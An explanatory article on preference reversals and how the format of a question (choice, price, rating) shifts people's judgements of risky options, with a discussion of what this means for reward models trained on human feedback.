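# How the way of asking changes human feedback about risky outcomes

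## What does it mean to ask someone about a risky outcome?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs, instead of on a goal that a programmer has written as a formula. Many of those judgements concern things that might go well or badly. Economists and psychologists studied such judgements long before language models existed, and they found that how a person judges a gamble depends partly on how the question is asked.

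Suppose an AI agent is repairing a shop's payment software and proposes two patches. The cautious patch is certain to fix some of the faults. The bold patch will probably fix all of them, but it may break the checkout page. A rater, meaning a person whose judgements developers use for training, might say which patch is better, give each a mark out of seven, or estimate how many hours of an engineer's time each is worth. All three answers seem to express the same opinion. If they don't, then when the agent later chooses between cautious and bold patches by itself, its choices will depend on which question the developers asked.

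### Lotteries, utility and attitudes to risk

Decision theorists would call the bold patch a lottery, or gamble, which is an option whose possible outcomes have stated or estimated probabilities. Here the rater has to estimate them, and might estimate an 80% chance of a complete repair and a 20% chance of a broken checkout page. The cautious patch is a lottery with only one possible outcome.

When the outcomes are amounts of something, a lottery has an expected value, which is the sum of the amounts, each multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of 100 dollars, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 50 dollars. Plenty of people would still rather have 40 dollars in hand. Expected utility makes room for them. It replaces each amount with a utility, a number for how much the person values that outcome, and then takes the same weighted sum. For someone whose utility for x dollars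 is the square root of x, the lottery comes to

$$0.5\times\sqrt{100}+0.5\times\sqrt{0}=5.$$

A sure 25 dollars also has a utility of 5. So 25 dollars is this person's certainty equivalent for the lottery, the sure outcome they find exactly as good as the lottery.

Risk attitude is how a person ranks lotteries against sure outcomes, and a simple test of it is to compare the certainty equivalent with the lottery's expected value. The person with square-root utility is risk-averse, because their certainty equivalent of 25 dollars is less than the expected value of 50. A risk-neutral person, whose utility is just the number of dollars, has a certainty equivalent of exactly 50. Someone whose utility is the square of the amount is risk-seeking and would want about 71 dollars to give the lottery up. The shape of the utility curve therefore determines the risk attitude. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern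 utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) builds risk aversion into its estimates by allowing only concave curves, on which each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

It is harder to say whether a rater is risk-averse about the patches. To call someone risk-averse, we have to compare a sure outcome with the average of a risky one, and we can't average a half-fixed program and a broken checkout page until we choose a scale, such as bugs fixed, hours lost or customers turned away. The same rater might be risk-averse on one scale and risk-neutral on another.

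Utilities do not need such a scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), a paper on collecting richer feedback for language models, lists the conditions among its own assumptions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
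- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the same chance of some third outcome dilutes both.

Continuity lets us express a rater's preferences as numbers. Suppose the broken checkout page has a utility of 0 and the complete repair has a utility of 1. Continuity implies that, for some probability p, the rater finds the partial repair exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of a complete repair and a broken page otherwise. The utility of the partial repair is then p. If the rater prefers the partial repair to a gamble with an 80% chance of a complete repair, we learn only that p is above 0.8.

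The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary because von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has no natural zero or unit. Anyone may add a constant to every utility, or multiply them all by a positive number, without changing any preference. With 5 + 3√x in place of √x, the lottery's expected utility is 20 instead of 5, but the certainty equivalent is still 25 dollars. Other changes can alter preferences between gambles. Squaring √x, for example, keeps sure amounts in the same order but makes the risk-averse person risk-neutral. Because the unit is arbitrary, there is also no fixed way to convert one person's utilities into another's. Reward models pool many people's answers anyway, and *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists this practice among the field's working presumptions.

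### Probability weighting and loss aversion

Real people break these conditions in regular ways. The best-known account of how they do it is prospect theory, the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It keeps the weighted sum and changes both of its ingredients:

$$V=\sum_i w(p_i)\,v(x_i).$$

The function w represents probability weighting, which is treating stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are when valuing a lottery. According to *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984), people give too much weight to sure things and improbable events, relative to events of moderate probability. Suppose a rater gives the partial repair a utility of 0.7. Expected utility favours the bold patch, at 0.8 against 0.7, but a rater who treats an 80% chance as 65% will choose the cautious patch. Somebody who sees only the choice cannot tell this rater from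 one who weighs probabilities correctly and values the partial repair at 0.85.

The function v measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the current situation. Loss aversion means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. If losses count double, a coin flip to win or lose 100 dollars is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50, so the person turns it down. A broken checkout page is a loss because the page works today. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people tend to avoid risk when choosing among gains and seek it when choosing among losses. So the rater's answer could depend on whether they read that the cautious patch "cures seven faults" or that it "leaves three in place".

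### Six ways to ask

Elicitation formats differ in what the rater sees and has to produce. The table shows how the square-root person would respond to a 50% chance of 100 dollars in each of the six main formats.

| Format | What the rater sees | Answer with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which would you rather have, the lottery or 30 dollars for certain? | The 30 dollars |
| Stated price | You own the lottery. What is the lowest price at which you would sell it? | 25 dollars |
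| Price list | Rows that each offer the lottery or a sure amount: 10 dollars, then 20, 30, 40 and so on. Mark one side in every row. | The lottery at 10 and 20, the money from 30 on |
| Probability equivalent | What chance of 100 dollars would be exactly as good as 36 dollars for certain? | 60% |
| Rating | How attractive is the lottery, from 1 to 7? | Any mark, provided that better options never get lower ones |
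| Ranking | Put these in order: the lottery, 20 dollars, 30 dollars. | 30 dollars, the lottery, 20 dollars |

The stated price, the price list and the probability equivalent are all valuation tasks, in which the rater supplies the number that makes two options equally good. With a price list, the rater does this through a series of choices, which only narrow the certainty equivalent to an interval, here between 20 and 30 dollars. A rating is the least precisely defined response, because utility theory doesn't specify what a 5 means.

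People generally ask more to sell a bet than they would offer to buy it, so the wording of a price question matters too. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to imagine owning a ticket to play a bet and to name the lowest price at which they would sell it. In a separate experiment, other students named the highest price they would pay to play. A small gap between selling and buying prices is compatible with expected utility theory, because the seller starts out owning the bet and the buyer does not.

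A student who only imagines owning a bet loses nothing by naming an unrealistic price for it. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a rule meant to give people a financial reason to price honestly, and Lichtenstein and Slovic used it with 14 students who played for real money. Each student named a selling price for each bet, and the experimenter later spun a roulette wheel to draw a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the student's price, the experimenter bought the bet for the amount of the counteroffer. Otherwise, the student played the bet.

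The student's asking price determines whether a sale happens, but not the amount paid. Suppose the student's certainty equivalent is 25 dollars. If the student asks for 40, a counteroffer of 30 leads to no sale, and the student keeps a lottery worth 25 instead of receiving 30. If the student asks for 10, a counteroffer of 15 forces a sale at a loss. Asking for 25 avoids both mistakes, whatever counteroffer the wheel produces.

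That argument holds for people who satisfy the independence condition, and it implies that the range of possible counteroffers should not affect the price they state. Lichtenstein and Slovic told their students this. But *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism*, a paper in *Management Science*, cites a growing body of experiments in which people's stated willingness to pay changes with the distribution of the random prices. The rule rewards honest answers, but a person may not have one fixed price to report.

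Prices are also used in feedback on language models. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* had labellers rank a model's responses from best to worst and state how much they would pay to move from a worse response to a better one. No money changed hands, which the paper defends by citing earlier evidence that real and hypothetical prices do not differ much. That evidence reasonably justifies leaving out payment, but it does not show whether asking labellers for a price would reveal the same preferences as asking them to choose.

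### From answers to a trained system

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward for everything the system tries. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for not getting these rewards directly from people: people would have to give them so often that it is too much work, learning slows down while the system waits for each answer, and people find it hard to give numbers consistently. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human judgements and use them to train a reward model, which can then score any output by itself.

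Developers usually work with comparisons between responses, even when workers gave another kind of feedback. Lambert and colleagues describe projects in which workers picked the better of two responses, ranked a group of responses, or scored six or more responses from 1 to 5 and then ranked them. Developers often convert all of these judgments into pairs, with one response marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". A ranking of six responses yields fifteen such pairs. The conversion usually discards the size of the gap between two responses and any record of the question that the worker answered.

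To turn pairs into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as standard, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. If the score r is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

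$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ is the logistic function, so two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Conversely, if raters prefer the cautious patch 75 times in 100, its score should be about 1.1 higher than the bold patch's.

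The reward model is a neural network that computes r. Training adjusts the network so as to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen item leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so it penalises confident mistakes the most. The formula also applies to robotics. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gives it for annotators who compare two segments of a robot's behaviour, and describes such yes-or-no preferences as ambiguous and noisy in practice.

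Choices between gambles are quite noisy. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people facing the same risky choice again give the same answer about 75–85% of the time. In their model, a person adds a random error to each lottery's expected utility and picks the lottery with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the model gives the Bradley–Terry formula, and the gap in scores equals the gap in expected utilities divided by the size of the errors. A score gap of 1.1 could therefore reflect a large difference in value judged by a careless rater, or a small one judged by a careful rater. Unlike Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, Bradley–Terry scores also have a unit, which is the amount of noise. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities, but doubling every score does.

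Developers then use the finished reward model to train a policy, the part of the system that decides what to do. For a language model, Lambert and colleagues explain, the whole response counts as one action and gets one score. A robot or a game-playing program collects rewards over many steps. In either case training pushes the policy π towards the highest expected reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r\,].$$

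This has the form of an expected utility, with the reward model's scores in place of the rater's utilities. Suppose the reward model scores finished repairs, giving 0 to a broken checkout page, 1.5 to a partial repair and 2 to a complete one. The bold patch then has an expected reward of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is more than the 1.5 for a partial repair, so the policy learns to be bold. If a partial repair scored 1.7 instead, the policy would learn to be cautious. Both sets of scores put the three outcomes in the same order, so both would pass a test that checked only which outcome scores higher. Kaufmann and colleagues warn more generally that the reward model learns from comparisons but developers then use it for something other than comparing, and the resulting policies may be poor.

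The policy's risk preference therefore depends on the spacing of the scores, which depends on the raters' answers. If a rater has one set of values and every format measures them with some noise, the choice of format matters only for cost and convenience. Economists and psychologists call this assumption procedure invariance, meaning that different formats reveal the same preference. It differs from Kahneman and Tversky's point about descriptions because the options and their wording can stay the same while only the kind of answer changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic pointed out that, under this assumption, a person who chooses one bet over another should also give it the higher price and the higher rating. They doubted the assumption and designed pairs of bets on which people would choose one bet but put the higher price on the other.

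## What is a preference reversal, and how often does it happen?

A preference reversal is the mismatch that Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their bets to produce: choosing one lottery but putting a higher price on the other. The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, reused the bets with prizes in dollars. One pair was:

- The P-bet: 35 chances in 36 of winning 4 dollars, and 1 chance in 36 of losing 1 dollar.
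- The \$-bet, or dollar bet: 11 chances in 36 of winning 16 dollars, and 25 chances in 36 of losing 1.50 dollars.

The P-bet nearly always wins a modest prize. The dollar bet usually loses, but its prize is four times as large. Their expected values are almost the same:

$$\text{P-bet: }\frac{35\times 4-1\times 1}{36}\approx 3.86\qquad\text{dollar bet: }\frac{11\times 16-25\times 1.50}{36}\approx 3.85$$

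Whether choosing or pricing, a risk-averse person should favour the P-bet and a risk-seeking person should favour the dollar bet, so neither attitude explains a reversal. Probability weighting doesn't explain one either, as long as the person weights the probabilities the same way in both tasks.

In the standard experiment, people first choose a bet from each of several pairs. Later they price each bet separately. Lichtenstein and Slovic's 173 students spent about an hour on other work between the two tasks. They chose the P-bet in 51% of cases, but gave it the higher price in only 12%. Of the 173, 127 reversed every time they had chosen the P-bet, later asking more for the dollar bet. Their prices averaged 7 cents below expected value for the P-bets and 3.56 dollars above it for the dollar bets.

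The reversals did not come from weak preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic had asked the students to mark the strength of each preference on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When students chose the P-bet but later priced the other bet higher, their average mark was 3.10. When they chose the P-bet and also priced it higher, the average was 3.06.

### Why the asymmetry matters

People's answers about gambles are noisy, so some of their choices and prices should conflict by chance. But noise should also produce the opposite reversal, in which people choose the dollar bet and ask more for the P-bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did this in 3.1% of cases, compared with 42.5% for the reversal the psychologists had predicted. In *Preference Reversal*, a review of the early experiments, Braga (2003) argues that this asymmetry is the real challenge to economic theory, since a theory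 of rational choice can tolerate some random error.

There is another way to describe the asymmetry. Let *a* be the share of cases in which someone chooses the P-bet and also prices it higher, *b* the share in which they choose the P-bet but price the dollar bet higher, and *c* the share with the opposite mismatch. Then

$$\underbrace{(a+b)}_{\text{choose the P-bet}}-\underbrace{(a+c)}_{\text{price the P-bet higher}}=b-c.$$

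For the 173 students, both sides equal about 39 percentage points. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) write that the usual finding is formally equivalent to people looking more risk-averse when they choose than when they state values. Researchers can therefore look for the asymmetry even when one group chooses and another prices. O'Donoghue and colleagues compiled hundreds of experiments, and in roughly 70–80% of them more people favored the safer option when choosing than when pricing, though they also argue that noise could account for many of these gaps.

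Lichtenstein and Slovic had considered noise themselves. In their model, a fraction *p* of people truly prefer the P-bet. People choose the wrong bet with probability *r* and put the two prices in the wrong order with probability *s*. A little algebra with their formulas gives

$$b-c=(2p-1)(s-r).$$

Noise can therefore produce an asymmetry only if most people prefer the same bet and one task is more error-prone than the other. If people make mistakes less than half the time, errors can shrink a majority but cannot overturn it. The students favoured the P-bet in 51% of their choices and the dollar bet in 88% of their price comparisons. No value of *p* gives both majorities, because the equations require *p*(1 − *p*) to be 0.295 and it cannot exceed 0.25.

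In *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013) rejected the noise model for these data. Their statistical test allowed for the possibility that a majority as small as 51% could have been due to chance.

### Can real money make it go away?

Of the fourteen students who played for real money, eleven reversed at least once, despite long instructions and two chances to reconsider each answer. In 1973 Lichtenstein and Slovic replicated the results in a Las Vegas casino with gamblers betting their own money.

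Grether and Plott doubted the result and described their own experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They objected, among other things, that the fourteen students had played for points and did not learn the exchange rate until the end. Braga describes how they dealt with this and other objections. They paid one group a flat 7 dollars, while a second group played or sold bets for real dollars, with prices set under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rule. Because winning early might make people bolder later, they paid out on only one decision, drawn at random at the end. In another experiment they avoided the language of selling, in case it made people haggle, and asked what exact amount would be as good as the bet. Despite these changes, reversals were about as common as before.

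The table sets these results beside those from 1971. The last two columns show the same asymmetry as the gap between choosing and pricing.

| Experiment | Chose P-bet, priced dollar bet higher | Chose dollar bet, priced P-bet higher | Chose P-bet | Priced P-bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, imagined bets, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% | 51.0% | 11.6% |
| 1971, imagined bets, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% | 53.2% | 38.8% |
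| 1971, real play for points, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% | 57.1% | 29.8% |
| 1979, flat payment, selling prices | 29.0% | 5.7% | 49.0% | 25.7% |
| 1979, real dollars, selling prices | 26.4% | 8.4% | 36.3% | 18.3% |

Grether and Plott concluded that real money had made the phenomenon stronger. Among people who chose the P-bet, the reversal rate rose from 56% in the flat-payment group to 70% in the group playing for dollars. Yet as a share of all answers, reversals of this kind fell slightly, from 29.0% to 26.4%. Both calculations are correct. The first rate rose because the group playing for dollars chose the P-bet less often, so a similar number of reversals made up a larger share of those choices. Braga points out that a third calculation, which starts from the prices instead of the choices, makes the usual asymmetry disappear in the group with real incentives. Money did not remove reversals,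 but whether it strengthened them depends on the denominator used.

Other economists tried harder to motivate people. In 1982 Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel multiplied the stated prizes by 100. The prizes were in play money, which determined each person's share of a real pot. People reversed 45% of their P-bet choices, compared with 67% for the same four pairs in Grether and Plott's experiment. Robert Reilly put each student's $4 credit on the desk at the start so that losses would feel real. This seems to have reduced reversals, though Reilly also changed other things.

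Glenn Harrison argued in 1994 that the experiments gave people hardly any reason to be careful, because an inconsistent answer cost them less than a cent per decision on average. Braga replies that nobody can observe this cost without knowing what the bet is worth to the person, and that Harrison's method could greatly understate it. When Harrison gave the P-bets a one-dollar advantage in expected value over the dollar bets, reversals of both kinds fell from 45% of answers to 10%. The drop is not very surprising, because a dollar was a large advantage for bets of this size. But rates of about 40% come from pairs that experimenters deliberately made close in value, so we shouldn't expect them for every pair of options a rater might compare.

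The most favourable reading of incentives comes from Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*, a re-evaluation of the existing experiments. Overall reversal rates in the replications ranged from 22% to 54%. Pooling the data gives a rate of 41% without incentives and 36% with payments that rewarded honest answers, a difference that was only marginally significant. The pattern of answers changed more:

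| Pooled experiments | Chose P-bet | Priced P-bet higher | All reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without incentives | 52% | 32% | 41% |
| With incentives | 41% | 28% | 36% |

Without incentives, people favoured the P-bet when choosing and the dollar bet when pricing. With incentives, they favoured the dollar bet in both tasks, and noise around a stable preference can explain this pattern. Berg and colleagues conclude that the noise model fits the data from experiments with incentives as well as any model could.

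The noise model's perfect fit shows that noise could have produced the answers, but not that it did. The model has three adjustable numbers, and the four possible combinations of choice and price give only three independent proportions to fit. For Grether and Plott's group with real incentives, the fitted numbers imply that only 12% truly preferred the P-bet, and that people erred in 32% of choices but 8% of price comparisons. It would be odd for people to err four times as often when choosing between two bets as when pricing them.

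Payment may not be necessary for the change. In their 2013 paper, Berg and colleagues had some people choose between bets and price them, then played the bets out without paying the winnings. These people chose the P-bet 60% of the time and priced it higher 50% of the time, compared with 67% and 40% when the bets weren't played. Berg and colleagues suggest that people use the outcomes to keep score. But each condition had only about 140 observations, and the overall reversal rate barely changed, from 41% to 39%.

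### Trades that lose money

A person who acts on both answers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose someone prefers the P-bet to the dollar bet, but says that the P-bet is worth 3.50 dollars and the dollar bet 6 dollars. An experimenter who owns both bets can then propose three trades:

1. The person buys the dollar bet for 6 dollars, which is what they said it was worth.
2. They swap it for the P-bet, which they said they would rather play.
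3. They sell the P-bet back for 3.50 dollars, which is what they said that one was worth.

The person is now 2.50 dollars poorer, and the experimenter has both bets again and can start over. Economists call this a money pump. Its weak point is the first trade, because many people who would ask 6 dollars to sell a bet would not pay 6 dollars to buy it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic used these trades as an argument when they interviewed the eleven students who had reversed in the experiment with real play and pressed them to change their answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the money pump. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they really felt. One student admitted to using two different models for the two tasks, but called them "sound enough" for betting and wouldn't change them.

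In 1990 Chu and Chu made people go through with the trades. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that the participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and that they applied the lesson to new pairs of bets. In later experiments by other economists, participants also applied it to hypothetical lotteries, mainly by lowering their prices for the dollar bets. Loomes and colleagues doubt that this tells us much about ordinary markets, where people rarely meet such a transparent money pump outside a confidence trick. People who label responses for a language model are also unlikely to meet one, since they never have to pay the prices they state.

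### What repeated markets did

Markets might make people more consistent by letting them see what happens to their prices. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people price bets in a second-price selling auction, in which the person with the lowest asking price sells at the second-lowest. In the first round, the usual reversals appeared with or without financial incentives. After five rounds, people's prices generally agreed with their choices, and the asymmetry in reversals was gone. People who priced bets individually under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rule gave similar answers to the auction group at first but different ones by the fifth round, so repetition alone was not enough to produce the auction's result.

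The auction may have helped people discover what the bets were worth to them. Loomes and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people may simply have moved their prices towards the ones they had seen. If four people ask 4, 5, 7 and 9 dollars, the sale takes place at 5, below the median of 6. Anyone who treats that price as a hint will ask for less next time. The dollar bet's price has further to fall, because few people would value the P-bet at much more or less than its 4-dollar prize. Reversals would then become rarer even if nobody had learned anything about their own preferences. In Cox and Grether's data, asking prices did follow earlier market prices.

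Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets with controls for this drift. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not decay. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) complicates both accounts. Braga and colleagues found little sign that people followed past prices, and strong evidence that they cut their bids after a bad result in the market. A moderate amount of trading eliminated the usual reversals, but the opposite asymmetry emerged with further trading. If the market had been revealing a preference people already held, their prices should have stopped changing once those prices matched their choices.

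## Why do choosing and pricing give different answers?

Someone who chooses the P-bet but asks more for the dollar bet may have named a bad price. Or their preferences may be circular, in which case both answers are accurate. The payment rule may reward a misleading price, or they may have one stable preference that the two tasks measure with different errors. Economists and psychologists have argued for all of these explanations, and experiments can separate some of them.

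### Prices draw attention to money

In 1975 Paul Slovic suggested that the units of an answer affect how people process information. Prices and prizes are both amounts of money, so people may give the prizes more weight when pricing a bet than when choosing between bets. Psychologists call this scale compatibility.

A small shift in the weight a person gives to the prize can reverse how they rank two bets. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, use a 94% chance of 4.75 dollars and a 19% chance of 23.50 dollars, which both have an expected value of about 4.47 dollars. Suppose a person scores each bet by multiplying the probability by the prize raised to a power *k*. If *k* is 0.9 when they choose, the safer bet scores 3.8 and the long shot scores 3.3. If *k* rises to 1.1 when they set prices, the safer bet scores 5.2 and the long shot scores 6.1.

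To tell a distorted price from a circular preference, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, had people choose between each bet and a sure amount of cash, in addition to the usual tasks of choosing between the bets and pricing each one. Suppose the cash is 4 dollars, and someone who chose the P-bet prices it at 3.50 and the dollar bet at 6. If both prices are right, this person should take the dollar bet over the cash and the cash over the P-bet, which is circular given their original choice. But if they take the cash over the dollar bet, their price of 6 was too high.

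This works whenever the cash lies between the two prices. Reversals of that kind divided as follows:

| Choices against the cash | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar bet over cash, cash over P-bet | Intransitive preferences | 10.0% |
| Cash over both bets | Dollar bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| Both bets over cash | P-bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| Cash over dollar bet, P-bet over cash | Both prices wrong | 18.4% |

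In 84% of these reversals, people priced the dollar bet too high. Tversky and colleagues found a similar reversal with delayed payments, where people chose a smaller, sooner payment but put a higher price on a larger, later one. Compatibility explains this too, since setting a price in dollars makes people give more weight to the dollar amounts, which favors the larger payment.

However, the diagnosis assumes that every answer reflects a settled preference, and someone who wavers between a bet and the cash could fall into any row of the table by chance. A later study of delayed payments allowed for such wavering and still found overpricing, but it also found a good deal of intransitivity. In *Preference Reversals: Time and Again* (2015), Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues found that people made choices significantly more slowly when those choices were part of a reversal. They attribute this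 to imprecise evaluations of the bets combined with overpricing.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Regret theory offers a way for both answers to be accurate. In 1983 Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden used it to explain preference reversals. Its central idea is that people compare what they would get with what they would have got from the other option, and that large regrets count for disproportionately more than small ones. Imagine a wheel that stops on each of three colours equally often:

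| Option | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar bet | 11 dollars | 0 | 0 |
| P-bet | 6 dollars | 6 dollars | 0 |
| Cash | 4 dollars | 4 dollars | 4 dollars |

Suppose a person squares the difference between two options on each colour, and picks the option with the larger total in its favour.

- P-bet against dollar bet: the P-bet is 6 ahead on blue and 5 behind on red. It wins by 36 to 25.
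- Dollar bet against cash: the dollar bet is 7 ahead on red and 4 behind on each of the other colours. It wins by 49 to 32.
- Cash against P-bet: the cash is 4 ahead on green and 2 behind on each of the other colours. It wins by 16 to 8.

This person prefers the P-bet to the dollar bet, the dollar bet to the cash, and the cash to the P-bet. Their certainty equivalents are about 4.56 dollars for the dollar bet and 3.51 for the P-bet, so they show a preference reversal without making any mistake: they choose the P-bet but price the dollar bet higher.

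This explanation accounts only for reversals in the first row of the table from 1990, and there were few of those. Shubatt and Yang add that regret-based explanations are specific to lotteries and don't cover the reversals with delayed payments. Circular preferences may well exist, but they don't seem to be the main source of the asymmetry.

### When the pricing rule stops rewarding honesty

Perhaps the people were fine and the experimenters' payment rule was at fault. Charles Holt in 1986, and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra in 1987, pointed out that the usual ways of paying for honest answers depend on the independence condition. For the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rule, the argument goes like this:

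1. Naming a price *s* amounts to choosing a two-stage lottery: the random counteroffer decides whether the person sells, and if they don't, they play the bet.
2. Raising the price slightly matters only if the counteroffer falls in the small gap between the old price and the new one. In that event, the person now keeps the bet instead of receiving about *s* dollars.
3. By independence, a person who prefers the bet to *s* dollars still prefers it when the comparison is one small part of a larger lottery. So they should keep raising the price until it reaches their certainty equivalent.
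4. Without independence, the rest of the two-stage lottery can change how the person compares the bet with *s* dollars. The best price may then be something else.

For an expected utility maximiser facing counteroffers spread evenly from 0 to *B*, steps 2 and 3 come down to one derivative:

$$EU(s)=\frac{1}{B}\left[s\,U(\text{bet})+\int_s^B u(x)\,dx\right],\qquad \frac{dEU}{ds}=\frac{U(\text{bet})-u(s)}{B}.$$

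The derivative is zero when the utility of *s* dollars equals the expected utility of the bet.

Now take someone who values each dollar equally but squares probabilities, so that a 50% chance of a prize counts as 25%. In a lottery with many prizes, they square the chance of getting at least each amount. Certainty keeps its full weight, because one squared is one. This person's preferences are perfectly transitive, but they violate independence. If counteroffers range evenly from 0 to 100 dollars, and the person treats both stages as a single lottery, the results are:

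| Bet | Certainty equivalent | Best price to state |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 32 dollars | 25.92 dollars | 28.75 dollars |
| 50% chance of 100 dollars | 25.00 dollars | 38.20 dollars |

In a straight choice, this person takes the 90% chance of 32 dollars. Under the pricing rule, they do best by asking almost 10 dollars more for the other bet. They find sure payments especially attractive, but pricing involves no sure payment because they can't know in advance which counteroffer they will get. Without the added appeal of certainty, money is less attractive relative to the risky bet.

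Paying people for one decision drawn at random, as Grether and Plott did, has the same weakness. All the decisions together form a single lottery, so if a person violates independence, their best answer to one question may depend on the other questions.

The logic is hard to fault, but reversals also occur where the argument does not apply. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students often reversed when the bets were imaginary and no payment rule applied. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, describe two further tests. In one, Tversky and colleagues used prices only to rank the bets. They randomly selected either the choice or the pricing task, and the person played the bet they had chosen or priced higher in that task. Anyone who preferred the P-bet could guarantee playing it by choosing it and pricing it higher. In the other test,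 James Cox and Seth Epstein let people play the bet they had priced higher and bought the other bet from them for a flat fee. Reversals persisted in both experiments, so the pricing rule can't be responsible for all of them.

### One preference, two amounts of noise

O'Donoghue and colleagues question whether a gap between choices and prices needs a cause beyond ordinary inconsistency, as the explanations so far assume. In their account, each person has one stable value for a lottery, but choices and valuations may contain different amounts of noise.

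Suppose a lottery is worth 10 dollars to someone and the sure offer is 8 dollars. Each time they answer, they act as if the lottery were worth 10 plus a random error. With normally distributed errors, they favour the safe option with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{8-10}{\text{standard deviation}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 4 dollars in choices, they take the sure 8 dollars 31% of the time. If it is 2 dollars in prices, they price the lottery below 8 only 16% of the time. An experimenter would conclude that this person is more risk-averse when choosing, though their preference is the same in both tasks. With a sure offer of 12, the figures would be 69% for choices and 84% for prices, and the person would look more risk-averse when pricing.

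More noise moves the probability of each answer closer to one half, but not past it. As long as errors are symmetric around zero, a person with a stable preference has choice and valuation probabilities on the same side of one half. In the example, the first pair is below one half and the second pair is above it.

This rule need not hold for a group of such people. Suppose half the group prefers the safe option and always chooses it, but prices the two options almost at random. The other half prefers the risky option and always prices it higher, but chooses almost at random. The safe option will then be favoured in about 75% of the group's choices but only about 25% of its valuations, although nobody's preference has changed. This gap of about 50 percentage points is the largest that symmetric noise can produce. The gap among Lichtenstein and Slovic's 173 students was 39 points, which is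 within that limit.

To see how often noise alone could explain the difference, O'Donoghue and colleagues gathered two sets of experiments. The earlier set has 323 experiments, of which 314 come from the literature on preference reversals and nine compare single choices with price lists. The newer set has 424 experiments from two projects in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. The table shows the share of experiments that fell outside the range a stable preference allows, and the share that did so by a statistically significant margin.

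| Assumptions besides stable preferences | Evidence against stability | 323 earlier experiments | 424 newer experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical noise in both tasks | Any difference between the two shares | 67% significant | 55% significant |
| Symmetric noise unrelated to preferences, and symmetric preferences across people | Shares on opposite sides of one half | 45% outside, 20% significant | 23% outside, 12% significant |
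| Symmetric noise unrelated to preferences | Shares outside a wider region | 16% outside, 9% significant | 4% outside, 0.5% significant |
| Symmetric noise only | A gap of more than 50 points | 11% outside, 3% significant | 1% outside, none significant |

The top row shows the traditional test. It rejects equality in 56% of experiments in each set if we look only for an excess of safe choices over safe valuations. Most of these rejections disappear once we allow the two tasks to differ in noise.

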